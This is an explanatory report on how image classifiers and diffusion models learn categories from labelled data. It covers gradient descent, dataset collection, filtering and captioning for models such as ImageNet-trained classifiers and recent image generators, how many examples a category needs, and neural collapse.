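# How image classifiers and diffusion models learn categories from labelled examples, and why their internal features are hard to interpret

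## Images, labels and learned features

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and gives a probability for each category on a fixed list, for instance 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat". A diffusion model takes a label or caption such as "dog" and makes a new picture to match, starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Both programs learn from pictures that developers have collected with labels or captions, rather than from a definition of each category. An automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until it can sort the pictures by label or make new ones that match a label or caption.

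Researchers who study image classifiers and diffusion models ask how labelled examples produce something inside the model that functions as a category, and why developers struggle to say what a model has learned even though they can read every number in it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Developers choose the pictures, the labels, the layout of the network and the training procedure, and training then sets the numbers inside the model.

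### Pictures as numbers

A digital colour image is an array of numbers. Each pixel has three, for the strength of red, green and blue, and each usually runs from 0 to 255, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in a Stanford lecture on classifiers (2025), therefore has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. There are 256 to the power of 3,072 possible pictures of this size, a number with about 7,400 digits, and nearly all of them look like static. Photographs of dogs make up a tiny, scattered share, and no rule about single pixels can identify them, because moving the dog slightly to the left changes many of the numbers but not the label.

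A labelled training set is a list of pairs (x, y), where x is a picture and y is its label. The label may be a class name ("dog"), a few tags or a whole caption. Class names were long the standard in research on image generation. *GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a public collection of captioned images, describes a shift towards rich text captions.

The simplest program that can learn from such a list multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score. A dog-and-cat classifier has one set of 3,072 weights for "dog" and another for "cat", and it picks the label with the higher score.

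A neural network stacks many steps of this kind in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by its own weights, applies a simple nonlinear operation (often setting negative numbers to zero) and passes the result to the next layer. Without the nonlinear operation, the stack would be equivalent to a single multiplication. A network with more layers can have fewer weights. A demonstration network on the course page at Stanford sorts 32-by-32 pictures into ten classes with 17 layers but only about 7,000 weights, while the one-layer program would need 30,720 for the same job. The deeper network needs fewer because it slides the same small grids of weights across the whole picture.

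### One step of training

Training starts from random weights, so the first outputs are useless. To improve them, the developer needs a loss, a formula that measures the gap between the model's output and the correct answer as a single number. A lower loss is better. MIT's *Neural Networks*, a chapter of lecture notes, writes the loss as L(guess, actual) and sums it over all the pairs in the training set. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, and diffusion models use a loss that measures how well they remove noise.

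Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Since the gradient points uphill, the procedure moves the weights the opposite way. Boston University's *Neural Networks I* gives the rule, which in words is:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

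The learning rate sets the size of the step. Suppose a model has two weights, 0.2 and 0.4, and a picture of a dog has two pixels with brightness 0.5 and 1.0. An output near 1 means "dog" and an output near 0 means "cat". The model's output is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.5. If the loss is the squared error, it is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. The gradient is 2 × (0.5 − 1) times each pixel value, which gives −0.5 and −1.0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weights are 0.25 and 0.5. The output rises to 0.625 and the loss falls to about 0.14.

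Training repeats this step over many pictures and usually stops when the loss on a separate set of examples no longer improves. The rule contains nothing about ears, tails or any other property of dogs. The second weight moved twice as far as the first only because its pixel was twice as bright. Any pattern in the numbers that correlates with the label can lower the loss, and the procedure cannot distinguish a pattern that belongs to dogs from one that happened to appear with them in the training set.

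### Two quantities a model can learn

A classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x, while a generator that takes labels learns p(x|y), the probability of an image given a label.

*Deep Generative Models* (He, 2024), a lecture course at MIT, distinguishes classifiers from generators by how many outputs are acceptable for each input. A classifier given a photograph of a beagle should output one label, whereas a generator given the word "dog" could output a great many pictures, such as a sleeping beagle, a wet poodle or a terrier in mid-jump. Training a generator to output the single best picture for each label therefore doesn't work. MIT's *Conditional Generative Models*, a chapter of a computer vision textbook, illustrates the problem with a shirt that comes in teal and in pink. A model trained to minimise squared error when predicting the shirt's colour from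 a black-and-white photograph does best by predicting the average, which is grey, even though no grey shirt exists. The average of all dog photographs would be a brownish smear for the same reason, so a generator has to learn the whole spread of possible pictures and then sample one.

A classifier's probabilities add up to 1 across its labels, while a generative model's add up to 1 across all possible pictures. Given a photograph of a toaster, a dog-and-cat classifier still has to divide the total between "dog" and "cat", and Krishna (2025) points out in a lecture at the University of Washington that the result has no useful interpretation. A generative model has to weigh pictures against each other. Krishna's examples include whether a dog is more likely to sit or to stand, and how likely a three-legged dog is compared with a three-armed monkey. A classifier can reach a low loss without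 learning any of this. If muzzle shape separates the dogs from the cats in the training set, the classifier doesn't have to learn how many legs a dog has.

*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, compares the two tasks to telling German from Portuguese and learning to speak both. A listener can tell the languages apart by attending to a few features that differ. Learning to speak them takes grammar and vocabulary, but a fluent speaker of both would also notice that Finnish is neither.

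Bayes' rule links the two quantities in one line:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) × p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is the probability of the label before anyone looks at the picture, and p(x) only rescales the result because it is the same for every label. Suppose a generator assigns a photograph three times as much probability under "dog" as under "cat". The probability that the photograph shows a dog is then 0.75 if dogs and cats are equally common, but 0.25 if nine animals in ten are cats.

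So a generator can serve as a classifier. With equally common labels, the rule reduces to picking the label under which the picture is most probable. This is a slow way to classify because, as *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) notes, it requires computing p(x|y) separately for every label. Turning a classifier into a generator is harder because, as He observes, one still needs p(x), a model of how probable each picture is. A classifier does not supply p(x), and modelling it is most of what makes generation difficult.

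### What happens inside the network

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, but the activations change from picture to picture. Activations are the numbers that the network's units produce for a particular input, and a unit is one position in a layer's output. *Representation Learning*, a chapter of MIT lecture notes, compares the weights to a dictionary and the activations to the result of looking something up. If training has gone well, two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel and still give similar activations.

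A representation is the set of all activations of one layer for one input. If the layer has 512 units, the representation is a list of 512 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space called activation space. An embedding is also a list of numbers that stands for a label, a caption or an image inside the model. The two terms overlap, and MIT's notes treat a layer's activations as an embedding of the image. The separate term is most useful for text. A generator cannot do arithmetic on the word "dog", so it first converts the caption into an embedding, then passes that to the denoiser, the network that removes the noise.

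The term "feature" can cause confusion because it has a broad and a strict sense. In the broad sense, a feature is any property of the input that the activations encode, such as floppy ears, short fur or the glare of a camera flash, whether or not people have a word for it. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a feature is a structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and also has a causal role, so that strengthening or suppressing it changes what the model does. A classifier's activations may encode the lawn behind a dog, and a researcher may be able to detect the lawn from them, even though the classifier's answer does not depend on it. The lawn would then be a feature only in the broad sense. Many units also respond to several unrelated things, so not every feature has its own unit.

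### What a "statistical descriptor" might be

People sometimes say that a model learns a statistical descriptor of a category. The phrase is loose enough to cover three different objects.

A one-layer classifier has a weight vector for each class. The 3,072 weights for "dog" have the same layout as a picture, so they can be displayed as one. Johnson (2022), in a lecture at the University of Michigan, calls this picture the category's template. He illustrates its weakness with the template for "horse", which has two heads because horses in photographs face both ways and one template has to match them all.

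It may mean a direction in activation space. If pictures of dogs push a layer's activations in a certain direction, whatever else the pictures contain, then one can measure how much "dog" there is in a new picture by how far its activations lie along that direction, and one can try to add "dog" by shifting the activations along it. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that networks represent concepts this way as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list a fair number of counterexamples. In the last layer of a typical deep classifier, the direction and the weight vector for "dog" are roughly equivalent, because the score for "dog" is the layer's activations multiplied by those weights. In the middle of a network, or in a generator that works from captions, no row of weights is labelled with the category, so researchers have to search for a direction without knowing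 whether one exists.

In a diffusion model, the category "dog" may also mean the learned distribution, p(x|dog), which covers every picture the model could generate for that label and how probable each one is. The weights and the sampling procedure together determine this distribution, but the model file doesn't list it. In practice, people study it mainly by generating pictures from it. A model that fits its finite set of training examples too closely will, in the extreme case, reproduce them.

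A claim that researchers have "found" a model's idea of a dog is therefore unclear until we know which of these objects they found. A template for "dog" gives very little information about the range of dogs a generator can draw.

### Three senses of "not understood"

The complaint that nobody understands these models also runs several problems together.

Some companies keep a model's weights secret and run it on their own servers. Their staff can inspect the weights, but outsiders see only the pictures the model produces.

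When a model's weights are public, anyone can download the file and read every number in it, but the file does not explain what each number is for. Barez and colleagues point out that artificial networks are in one respect much easier to study than brains, since researchers can observe and alter their internal states directly. Even with this access, researchers still do not understand how the networks work. A model's developers face the same problem as anyone who downloads it, although they know more about how they trained it.

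The training data are sometimes unknown. Chandrasegaran and colleagues write that developers of the leading image and video generators seldom publish training details, and that many industrial laboratories rely on proprietary datasets. Publishing a model's weights does not solve this, because the weights do not include the training images. Developers have their own data, which puts them well ahead of everyone else, but having it does not mean they know everything in it. According to the same paper, the best open-weight models learned from hundreds of millions to billions of examples. A person who looked at one picture per second, without sleep, would need almost 32 years to see a billion.

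A company could end the secrecy of its weights or data by releasing them, but this would not make the weights understandable. That problem is behind the second question at the start, about developers who can read every number in a model and still cannot say what it has learned.

To study a network's internals, researchers must record and change its activations, and they often can't do either with closed models. Most of what outsiders know about learned categories therefore comes from open models. These findings probably also apply to the leading closed generators where the designs are similar, but the developers seldom publish enough for outsiders to check.

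## How collecting, filtering and captioning images defines a category

A model learns whatever the labelled set makes predictable, so developers shape a category before training starts, when they collect images, filter them, remove duplicates and attach labels. They shape it again when they decide how often each image appears in training. Some developers publish how they assembled their training images, and their accounts help explain where a learned category comes from.

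All of these decisions act on one quantity. Give each picture a weight w, the relative frequency with which the training procedure draws it. The share of one picture in the category "dog" is then:

share = w of that picture / sum of w over all pictures labelled "dog"

An image generator learns a smoothed version of each picture's share of its category's training data, which for the label "dog" is the distribution p(x|dog). Filtering out a picture sets its weight to zero, adding a second copy doubles its weight, and its label determines which category it counts toward. If 1,000 pictures are labelled "dog", 800 of them snapshots and 200 studio portraits, a quality filter that removes half of the snapshots raises portraits from 20% of the category to 33%. If the developer then draws each portrait twice as often during training, portraits rise to 50%, even though no label has changed.

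### ImageNet: search terms and votes

ImageNet dates from 2009 and was the standard dataset for research on classifiers, and later on generators, for more than a decade. Its most common version, ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 categories. The builders took the category names from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and used them as search terms to retrieve images automatically. Crowd workers then voted on whether each image contained the named object.

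This procedure removes bad search results, but it cannot determine which of several correct labels a picture should have. A photograph of a laptop on a desk shows both objects, and ImageNet labels it with whichever term the search used. When *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) asked annotators about other candidate labels in the same way, they accepted several for the same picture. For nearly 40% of the images, they chose another label at least as often as ImageNet's own. The workers could correct only some errors, so the search engine may largely have determined what each category looks like.

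Annotators who judge one label at a time also accept plausible mistakes. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) cites a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car". Each label seems acceptable until one sees the full list of categories. The same study found a handful of pairs of essentially duplicate categories, including two for sunglasses. A classifier can separate such a pair only by learning incidental differences in how the images were collected. These differences are one source of the shortcuts covered in a later section.

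Estimates of ImageNet's labelling problems vary. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reviews several attempts to relabel the validation images, which researchers use to test classifiers. One attempt found that about 15% of these images show more than one category and about 6% are ambiguous, while another estimated that about 20% of the labels are wrong. The review also describes groups of duplicate images in which every copy has a different label.

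*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) argues that earlier corrections of ImageNet were inconsistent because they kept its flawed list of categories. For the study, trained staff viewed related categories together and labelled at least the objects that a person notices within five seconds. The study also found that ImageNet's errors had carried over into test sets that other researchers derived from it.

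Random and systematic labelling errors affect a learned category differently. Wrong labels scattered at random mostly make the classifier less certain. But if annotators regularly accept feather boas as quills, training rewards the classifier for including feather boas in the category "quill".

### Collecting from the web

Generators need far more pictures than crowd workers can check. LAION-5B, a public collection used to train several versions of the open generator Stable Diffusion, came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Gupta and Passerone (2026) summarise the process in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*. The builders used software to search the archive for images with alt text, a description for readers who cannot see the picture, and downloaded 12 to 15 billion image-text pairs. They then discarded poor matches using CLIP, a pair of networks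 that score how well a text fits an image, which left 5.85 billion pairs. A picture of a dog therefore stayed in the collection only if CLIP scored it as a good enough match for its text, which probably made unusual dogs and unusual descriptions less likely to be kept.

Web collections also reproduce the web's imbalances, even after deliberate balancing. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, examined the search statistics of MetaCLIP, a later model of the same type as CLIP. To balance the data, its developers accepted at most 20,000 images for each of 500,000 search queries. The average query produced only about 1,200 images, and more than half, including "poke bonnet" (a traditional hat), produced fewer than 50. Some queries overlapped, such as "sneaker" and "running shoes", so the same kind of object was collected under both. Images found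 under "keyboard" often contained a computer mouse as well. If the captions do not mention the mouse, a generator is likely to learn it as part of what "keyboard" means.

GPIC, the public collection by Chandrasegaran and colleagues, started from 110,569,761 images with licences that permit reuse, 87.7% from the photo-sharing site Flickr and 12.3% from Wikimedia. Its categories therefore reflect what Flickr users photograph and are willing to share under such licences. The developers list amplifying these platform biases as a risk.

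Developers can also choose how much of each kind of image to include in the training data. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), about 55% of the training data for the generator Qwen-Image is in a broad group called Nature, which includes animals, food and indoor scenes. Another 27% is design and art, 13% shows people, and 5% is text that software rendered as images.

### What the filters remove

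GPIC's filters removed very little. The table gives each step in order, with the share of the source images that it cut.

| Step | What it removes | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Extreme resolutions or proportions | about 0.01% |
| Size | Longest side under 256 pixels | not reported |
| Quality | Near-blank, badly blurred, too dark or too bright images | about 0.3% |
| Safety | Images flagged as unsafe | about 0.35% |
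| Duplicates | Copies and near-copies | not reported |

These steps removed about 8.4% of the images, leaving 101.3 million. The size rule and the removal of duplicates must therefore together account for roughly 7.7 percentage points of that reduction. The quality and safety checks both used Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The same model later wrote the captions, so its weaknesses could affect both which images were kept and how the captions describe them.

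Filters for technical quality can unintentionally alter categories. One of Qwen-Image's filters discards images with large uniform regions and little visual content. A photograph of thick fog fits that description, so the category "fog" probably loses some of its most typical examples.

Aesthetic filters select images by predicting which ones people would like. *Nucleus-Image* (Nucleus AI Team, 2026) describes a generator whose developers scored every real photograph with a small network calibrated on human preferences. They kept only those that scored above 5.0, which left about 580 million. They then added about 115 million synthetic images, which did not have to pass the aesthetic test. Some came from other diffusion models, so what Nucleus-Image learns about a category depends partly on what an earlier generator learned. The Qwen team did not use such images because of the risk of visual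 artefacts, distorted text and biases.

An aesthetic score reflects the tastes of the people whose ratings trained the predictor. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which developers have widely used to select training images for models such as Stable Diffusion. The predictor learned from scores given mainly by English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. When used to select about 1.2 billion images from LAION-5B, it kept a disproportionate share of those whose captions mention women and removed a disproportionate share of those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people.

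The filter's scores correlated with gender even though it had no instructions about gender, so selecting images by score changed who appears in the collection. The same thing can happen within a category. If raters prefer soft light and blurred backgrounds, the remaining dog photos will tend to have both, and the generator will draw a typical dog that way.

### Copies and near-copies

A picture that appears a hundred times in the training data has a hundred times the weight of one that appears once, so it can dominate a small category. Repetition is also a known cause of memorisation, which a later section covers.

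Exact copies are easy to find, because identical files give identical checksums. Near-copies, such as a cropped repost or the next frame in a burst of photographs, require a judgement about how similar is too similar. Chandrasegaran and colleagues converted each image into an embedding from a network built to detect copies, then measured how close the embeddings were on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Inspecting pairs by hand, they found that even pairs between 0.95 and 0.9625 could show visibly different pictures. They therefore settled on two cautious rules:

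- If two images score above 0.9625, remove the one with the lower resolution.
- Link all pairs that score above 0.90. If the links join five or more images into one group, keep only the image with the highest resolution.

These rules reduce a burst of five similar shots of one dog to a single picture, but keep a whole burst of four if no pair's similarity exceeds 0.9625. The thresholds thus determine how much one animal can contribute to the category. For Nucleus-Image, the developers removed 3% to 5% of a typical web sample as exact copies and about 8% more as near-copies. They kept one image from each group of near-copies, chosen for its resolution and quality score, so this step too favoured better-looking pictures.

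### Alt text as a label

Once the images are chosen, their labels determine which words a model associates with them. The labels for the first open image generators usually came from alt text, which is unreliable. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) note in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* that people without expertise often write alt text as a placeholder. They found many image-text pairs in which a concept appears in only the image or only the text.

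Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, found that on average only 60% of images whose captions named a famous person or art style showed that person or style. For example, some captions naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the mother of the actor Tom Cruise, belong to pictures that do not show her.

A word can also have several meanings. Parashar and colleagues give the example of "tiger", which appears in captions about tiger sharks and the golfer Tiger Woods. A text encoder, the part of a generator that converts captions into embeddings, can use the neighbouring words to distinguish these meanings. A caption that contains only "Tiger at the Masters" provides much less context.

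### Tags from hobbyists

Danbooru is a site where enthusiasts upload anime illustrations and tag them in detail by character, artist, scene and object. The public dataset drawn from it contains more than 8 million images. *Illustrious* (Park, Koh and colleagues, 2024) describes training an illustration generator on this dataset and is unusually frank about how tagging habits caused faults in the model.

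Taggers used the tag "doctor" both for a profession and for a particular character. When prompted for a boy who is a doctor, an early version of the model produced images that only weakly matched either word. The dataset also has noticeably more female than male characters, which made the results worse. Park and colleagues improved later versions by removing unfocused annotations and adding synthetic images with captions. The model could draw "stained glass" and "sword" accurately but had difficulty with "covering wound with left hand" because the dataset contained too few examples of that action.

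Park and colleagues removed only a few pictures, mainly those smaller than 768 by 768 pixels and some with extreme sizes or proportions, whereas most developers remove comics and low-quality images. They then gave each remaining picture a quality tag based on the rank of its score, from "worst quality" for roughly the bottom 8% to "masterpiece" for the top 8%, with four grades in between. Because typical scores had drifted over the years, they ranked pictures within a moving window. They also added tags for the period, from "oldest" for pictures up to 2017 to "newest" for those up to 2023.

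A model learns "masterpiece" the same way it learns "sword", from pictures that share the tag. The pictures tagged "masterpiece" all have high scores, so the category comes to include anything that tends to raise a picture's score, such as careful shading or a popular character. Adding "masterpiece" to a prompt may therefore change the picture's subject as well as its finish.

Developers often delete some tags at random during training so that the model can handle short prompts. Park and colleagues found that doing this with Illustrious occasionally made the model produce provocative images that nobody had requested. This probably happened because when a tag for provocative content was deleted but the content stayed in the picture, the model learned to associate that content with the remaining tags. The team stopped deleting tags for provocative content. The model could then associate the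 content with its own tags, and a user or developer could keep it out by suppressing those tags during generation.

### Captions written by models

Developers of recent generators increasingly use vision-language models to caption their training images. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists this relabelling among the training changes that progress now depends on.

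GPIC discards the original text. Of its captions, 1% are lists of tags, 45% are short, 45% are medium and 9% are long. The mixture matters because a generator trained only on long descriptions would have few examples of short prompts such as "a dog". The captions can still omit details. One short caption reads "A bird perches on a bare tree branch against a cloudy sky." The photographer may well have named the species in the Flickr title, but the generator never receives that title.

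An image generator cannot learn to attach a word to a distinction that is missing from its captions. Suppose that every kingfisher and every heron in a dataset has the caption "bird". The generator can still learn to draw both, because the pictures show both, and it will produce them in about the same proportions as in the dataset. But it cannot learn from these pairs that "kingfisher" refers to one and not the other. The text encoder's earlier training may help a little, but no picture in this dataset has the word in its caption.

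The generator also learns the captioner's mistakes. To choose a captioner, Chandrasegaran and colleagues built a test of 1,520 images and had a language model score the captions from 0 to 2 on several criteria. The model they chose scored 1.68 for overall summaries, slightly below a much larger model's 1.73. It had the best scores for spatial relations (1.60) and for assigning properties to the right objects (1.55), but both are well short of 2. If a captioner regularly confuses left and right, the generator will learn the same confusion. The test may also be somewhat lenient, because people produced the reference captions by editing machine drafts and may have overlooked what the drafts left out.

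Computing time also influenced the choice of model. The selected model generated about 56 short captions per second on one graphics processor, and captioning the whole collection took about 1,500 processor-hours.

Nucleus-Image keeps more of the original text. Its developers computed a CLIP-based score for how well each web text matched its image and treated the text in one of three ways:

- Above 0.65, they kept it.
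- From 0.30 to 0.65, they had a model write a better caption from both the image and the text, so that names and other specifics could survive.
- Below 0.30, they had a model write a new caption without relying on the old text.

These thresholds were set by comparison with a hand-labelled sample. Many images have several captions of different lengths, which gives about 1.5 billion image-caption pairs for 700 million images. The weak point is the CLIP score. If CLIP cannot recognise a rare orchid, it may give the correct name a low score, and the filter would then discard that name along with the worthless texts.

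The Qwen team gives a similar reason for keeping some web text. In one stage of training, it used images paired with their original text, machine captions, or a fusion of the two. The original text is noisier, but it contains names of plants and cartoon characters that machine captions often lack. The team also had to filter the machine captions, because some were only apologies for being unable to describe the image.

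Qwen-Image's captioner produces a structured record for each picture, with a caption and separate fields for the type of image, its style, any watermarks, and whether something such as a QR code obstructs the view. If many photographs of a product have a shop's watermark and no caption mentions it, the watermark becomes part of the category the model learns. With a separate field for watermarks, developers can find these pictures and remove them, as the Qwen team did in a later stage of filtering.

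### Weighting during training

Developers rarely sample all the remaining images equally often during training. The Nucleus team sorted its images into five quality tiers and, separately, into eight groups, ordered from broad material for early training to sharp, high-quality material for late training. Training began at low resolution and gradually shifted towards the later groups, with a small share of the earlier ones kept to preserve variety. A plain snapshot of a dog can therefore help the model learn what dogs look like but have little influence on how the finished model draws them.

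The Qwen team gave weak categories more weight by finding subjects on which the model performed poorly and searching for more pictures of them. Before the final stage, it sorted all the images into a hierarchy of categories inspired by WordNet, which also supplied ImageNet's search terms. It then kept only the images of the highest quality and aesthetic appeal in each category. This evens out the sizes of the categories, so a rare animal gains weight relative to a common one, but it also narrows each category by removing unattractive photographs.

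To limit such side effects, the Nucleus team began each caption with a short text stating the kind of image and its quality. They wanted the model to learn from mediocre photographs without producing mediocre pictures when prompted, much as Illustrious does with its quality tags. This is unlikely to separate quality from the rest of the caption completely. Better images in the Nucleus data generally have longer captions, so a long prompt may itself lead the model to produce a more polished picture.

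### How many examples a category needs

Udandarao and colleagues counted 4,029 concepts in five training collections. A pair counted only if the caption contained the concept and an image tagger also detected it in the picture. They then tested 34 models, 10 of the CLIP type and 24 image generators, and found a consistent relationship between the count n and performance:

performance ≈ a + b × log(n)

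Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test. Each equal gain in performance therefore requires multiplying the amount of data by the same factor. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures raises accuracy by 5 points, gaining another 5 points requires 100,000 pictures. The trend persisted after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests.

The main measure for the generators was an automatic score for aesthetic appeal, which is a poor guide to whether an image shows the right object, although human ratings and scores for how well images matched their text followed similar trends. The comparison is also between different concepts, and rare concepts may be harder for reasons other than their rarity.

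Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023), in *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, had Stable Diffusion generate 100 pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and used a classifier to check whether each picture showed the intended category. The classifier recognised most pictures of common categories but only about half of those from the rarest quarter of categories. The categories that failed had fewer than 10,000 examples in the training data, though many had thousands.

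The researchers suspected that the model had learned these rare categories but could generate them only from a small portion of the possible starting noise. They left the weights unchanged and used a few reference photographs, typically three to five, to search for better starting noise. Accuracy on rare categories rose considerably, which is decent evidence that the model had learned more about them than its images from ordinary prompts showed. However, the search compared its results with the reference photographs, so some of the improvement may come from the photographs.

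How often an object appears in captions also depends on which of its names is counted. Parashar and colleagues found that "ATM" is ten times as frequent in the LAION data as "cash machine", and that CLIP-type models recognised the object better under the more frequent name. For some categories, using a more common name does not help enough. CLIP's accuracy on "night snake" was below 10%, and the image generators DALL-E 3 and SD-XL both failed to draw one.

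Verma and colleagues asked how many training images a generator needs before it can produce recognisable pictures of a particular person or art style, a number they call the imitation threshold. Measuring it directly would require training many models on different numbers of images, which would cost an estimated $10 million for a single concept with 100,000 images available.

Instead, they used three existing models, Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.5 and 2.1. They gathered four sets of 400 concepts each, covering celebrities, politicians, classical art styles and modern art styles. For every concept, they counted the training images that actually showed it, generated 1,000 pictures, and measured how closely these resembled the training images. They then ordered the concepts by count and used a standard algorithm to find the count at which resemblance jumps. It was between 200 and 600 images, depending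 on the model and the type of concept.

The method assumes that the model treats an artist with 400 training images much as it would treat another artist if it had seen 400 of theirs. Verma and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it held. They also assume that every image of a concept contributes equally, which is harder to believe when some images are near-copies of the same portrait.

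Verma and colleagues found a threshold of a few hundred images that showed the person or style, whereas Samuel and colleagues found failures below 10,000 captions that named the category. This difference in what they counted explains only a small part of the gap. If 60% of captions were accurate for ordinary objects too, 10,000 captions would correspond to about 6,000 images. The rest of the gap may come from the difference between the tasks. A model that has seen millions of faces needs to learn only how one face differs from the others, but to draw a pay phone it must also learn the object's basic structure.

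These results are two to three years old, and the counts behind them come almost entirely from text that people wrote. Replacing that text with machine captions can change the counts. If a captioning model describes 500 photographs of a politician as "a man in a dark suit", the dataset still contains all 500 photographs, but none of them counts as an example for his name.

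## How a classifier learns to tell labelled categories apart

The label on a training picture affects a classifier only through the loss. Following one picture through the network shows how the classifier uses the loss to learn categories.

### From pixels to probabilities

ResNet-50 is a classifier from 2015 that researchers still use as a standard test case. It takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine these responses over larger areas. The network then averages the last layer's responses across the whole picture to get a list of 2,048 numbers, the final representation h. It computes its answer from h alone.

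The last step is the one-layer program from the start of the report, with h in place of the pixels. Each class has its own weight vector w and a constant b:

score = w · h + b

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, so a class scores highly when h points in much the same direction as the class's vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

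The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

### One update, worked through

Suppose the three classes are "dog", "cat" and "fox", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the picture shows a cat. The loss is −ln(0.245), or about 1.41.

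To lower the loss, the training procedure needs its slope with respect to each score. The loss equals the logarithm of the softmax total minus the correct class's score. The slope of the first term is the class's probability p, and the second term subtracts 1 for the correct class only. The slope of the loss is therefore p − y, where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These slopes are the errors, and they always add up to zero. Here they are 0.665 for "dog", −0.755 for "cat" and 0.090 for "fox".

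Because each score is w · h + b, the gradient for a class's vector is its error times h, and the update is:

new w = old w − learning rate × error × h

The table shows this calculation for a two-entry representation, h = (1, 2), with a learning rate of 0.1 and constants fixed at zero.

| Class | Old vector | Error | New vector | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0, 1) | 0.665 | (−0.067, 0.867) | 1.667 | 0.518 |
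| Cat (correct) | (1, 0) | −0.755 | (1.076, 0.151) | 1.378 | 0.388 |
| Fox | (2, −1) | 0.090 | (1.991, −1.018) | −0.045 | 0.094 |

The vector for "cat" has moved towards h, and the vectors for "dog" and "fox" have moved away from it. The loss falls to about 0.95, but "dog" still has the highest score, so the classifier would need another step or two to get this picture right. The probability of "fox" rises slightly even though its score fell, because the score for "dog" fell much further.

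After many such steps, the "cat" vector is roughly its random starting value, plus a share of h from every cat picture, minus a share of h from every other picture. This running total of corrections is, in the simplest sense, the descriptor of a category that the classifier learns. The size of each share depends on how wrong the classifier was when that picture came up, so pictures it already gets right add almost nothing.

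The same step also changes the earlier layers. The gradient for h is the sum of the class vectors, each multiplied by its error, which in this example is (−0.575, 0.575). The procedure passes this gradient back through the network and adjusts the earlier weights so that the picture's h moves in the opposite direction to the gradient, towards the old "cat" vector and away from the old "dog" vector. Training therefore adjusts the class vectors and the representations to fit each other.

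### Neural collapse

Developers often continue training after a classifier gets essentially every training picture right, because the loss can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what this mutual pull produces over the long run. They trained 480 networks of three designs on seven datasets, including ImageNet, and recorded the final representations of the training pictures. Four changes tended to occur together:

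- Representations of pictures from the same class gathered round their mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, became equally long and spread out at equal angles.
- Each class's weight vector lined up with its class mean.
- The classifier came to choose whichever class had the nearest mean.

The angle depends only on the number of classes, C. Its cosine approaches −1/(C − 1), the value at which C directions are all as far apart as possible. With three classes, the angle approaches 120 degrees, like the angle between lines drawn from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. With 1,000 classes, the cosine is about −0.001, so the class means are almost at right angles to each other.

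A fully collapsed representation keeps only the class of an image. A sleeping beagle and a wet poodle, both labelled "dog", would have the same h, so h would not encode the breed, the pose or the number of dogs. Because the angles between classes are all equal, the representation also loses information about which classes are similar. ImageNet's two near-identical categories for sunglasses would end up as far from each other as sunglasses are from a truck. The earlier layers may still encode some of this detail.

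Real classifiers only approach this state, and researchers disagree about whether approaching it helps. Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on new pictures improved as collapse progressed. They used classes of equal size and left out the random crops and flips that developers commonly apply to training pictures. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a smaller ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, showed the collapse on its training pictures but not on test pictures. In several settings, more collapse went with worse results on test pictures or new tasks. Both findings can be true, since the first follows networks during training and the second compares different settings. The result for new tasks is also expected if collapse discards detail, because a network that no longer distinguishes breeds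 is a poor starting point for a breed classifier.

The name is easy to confuse with model collapse, in which generative models get worse after training on generated data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats the two as unrelated.

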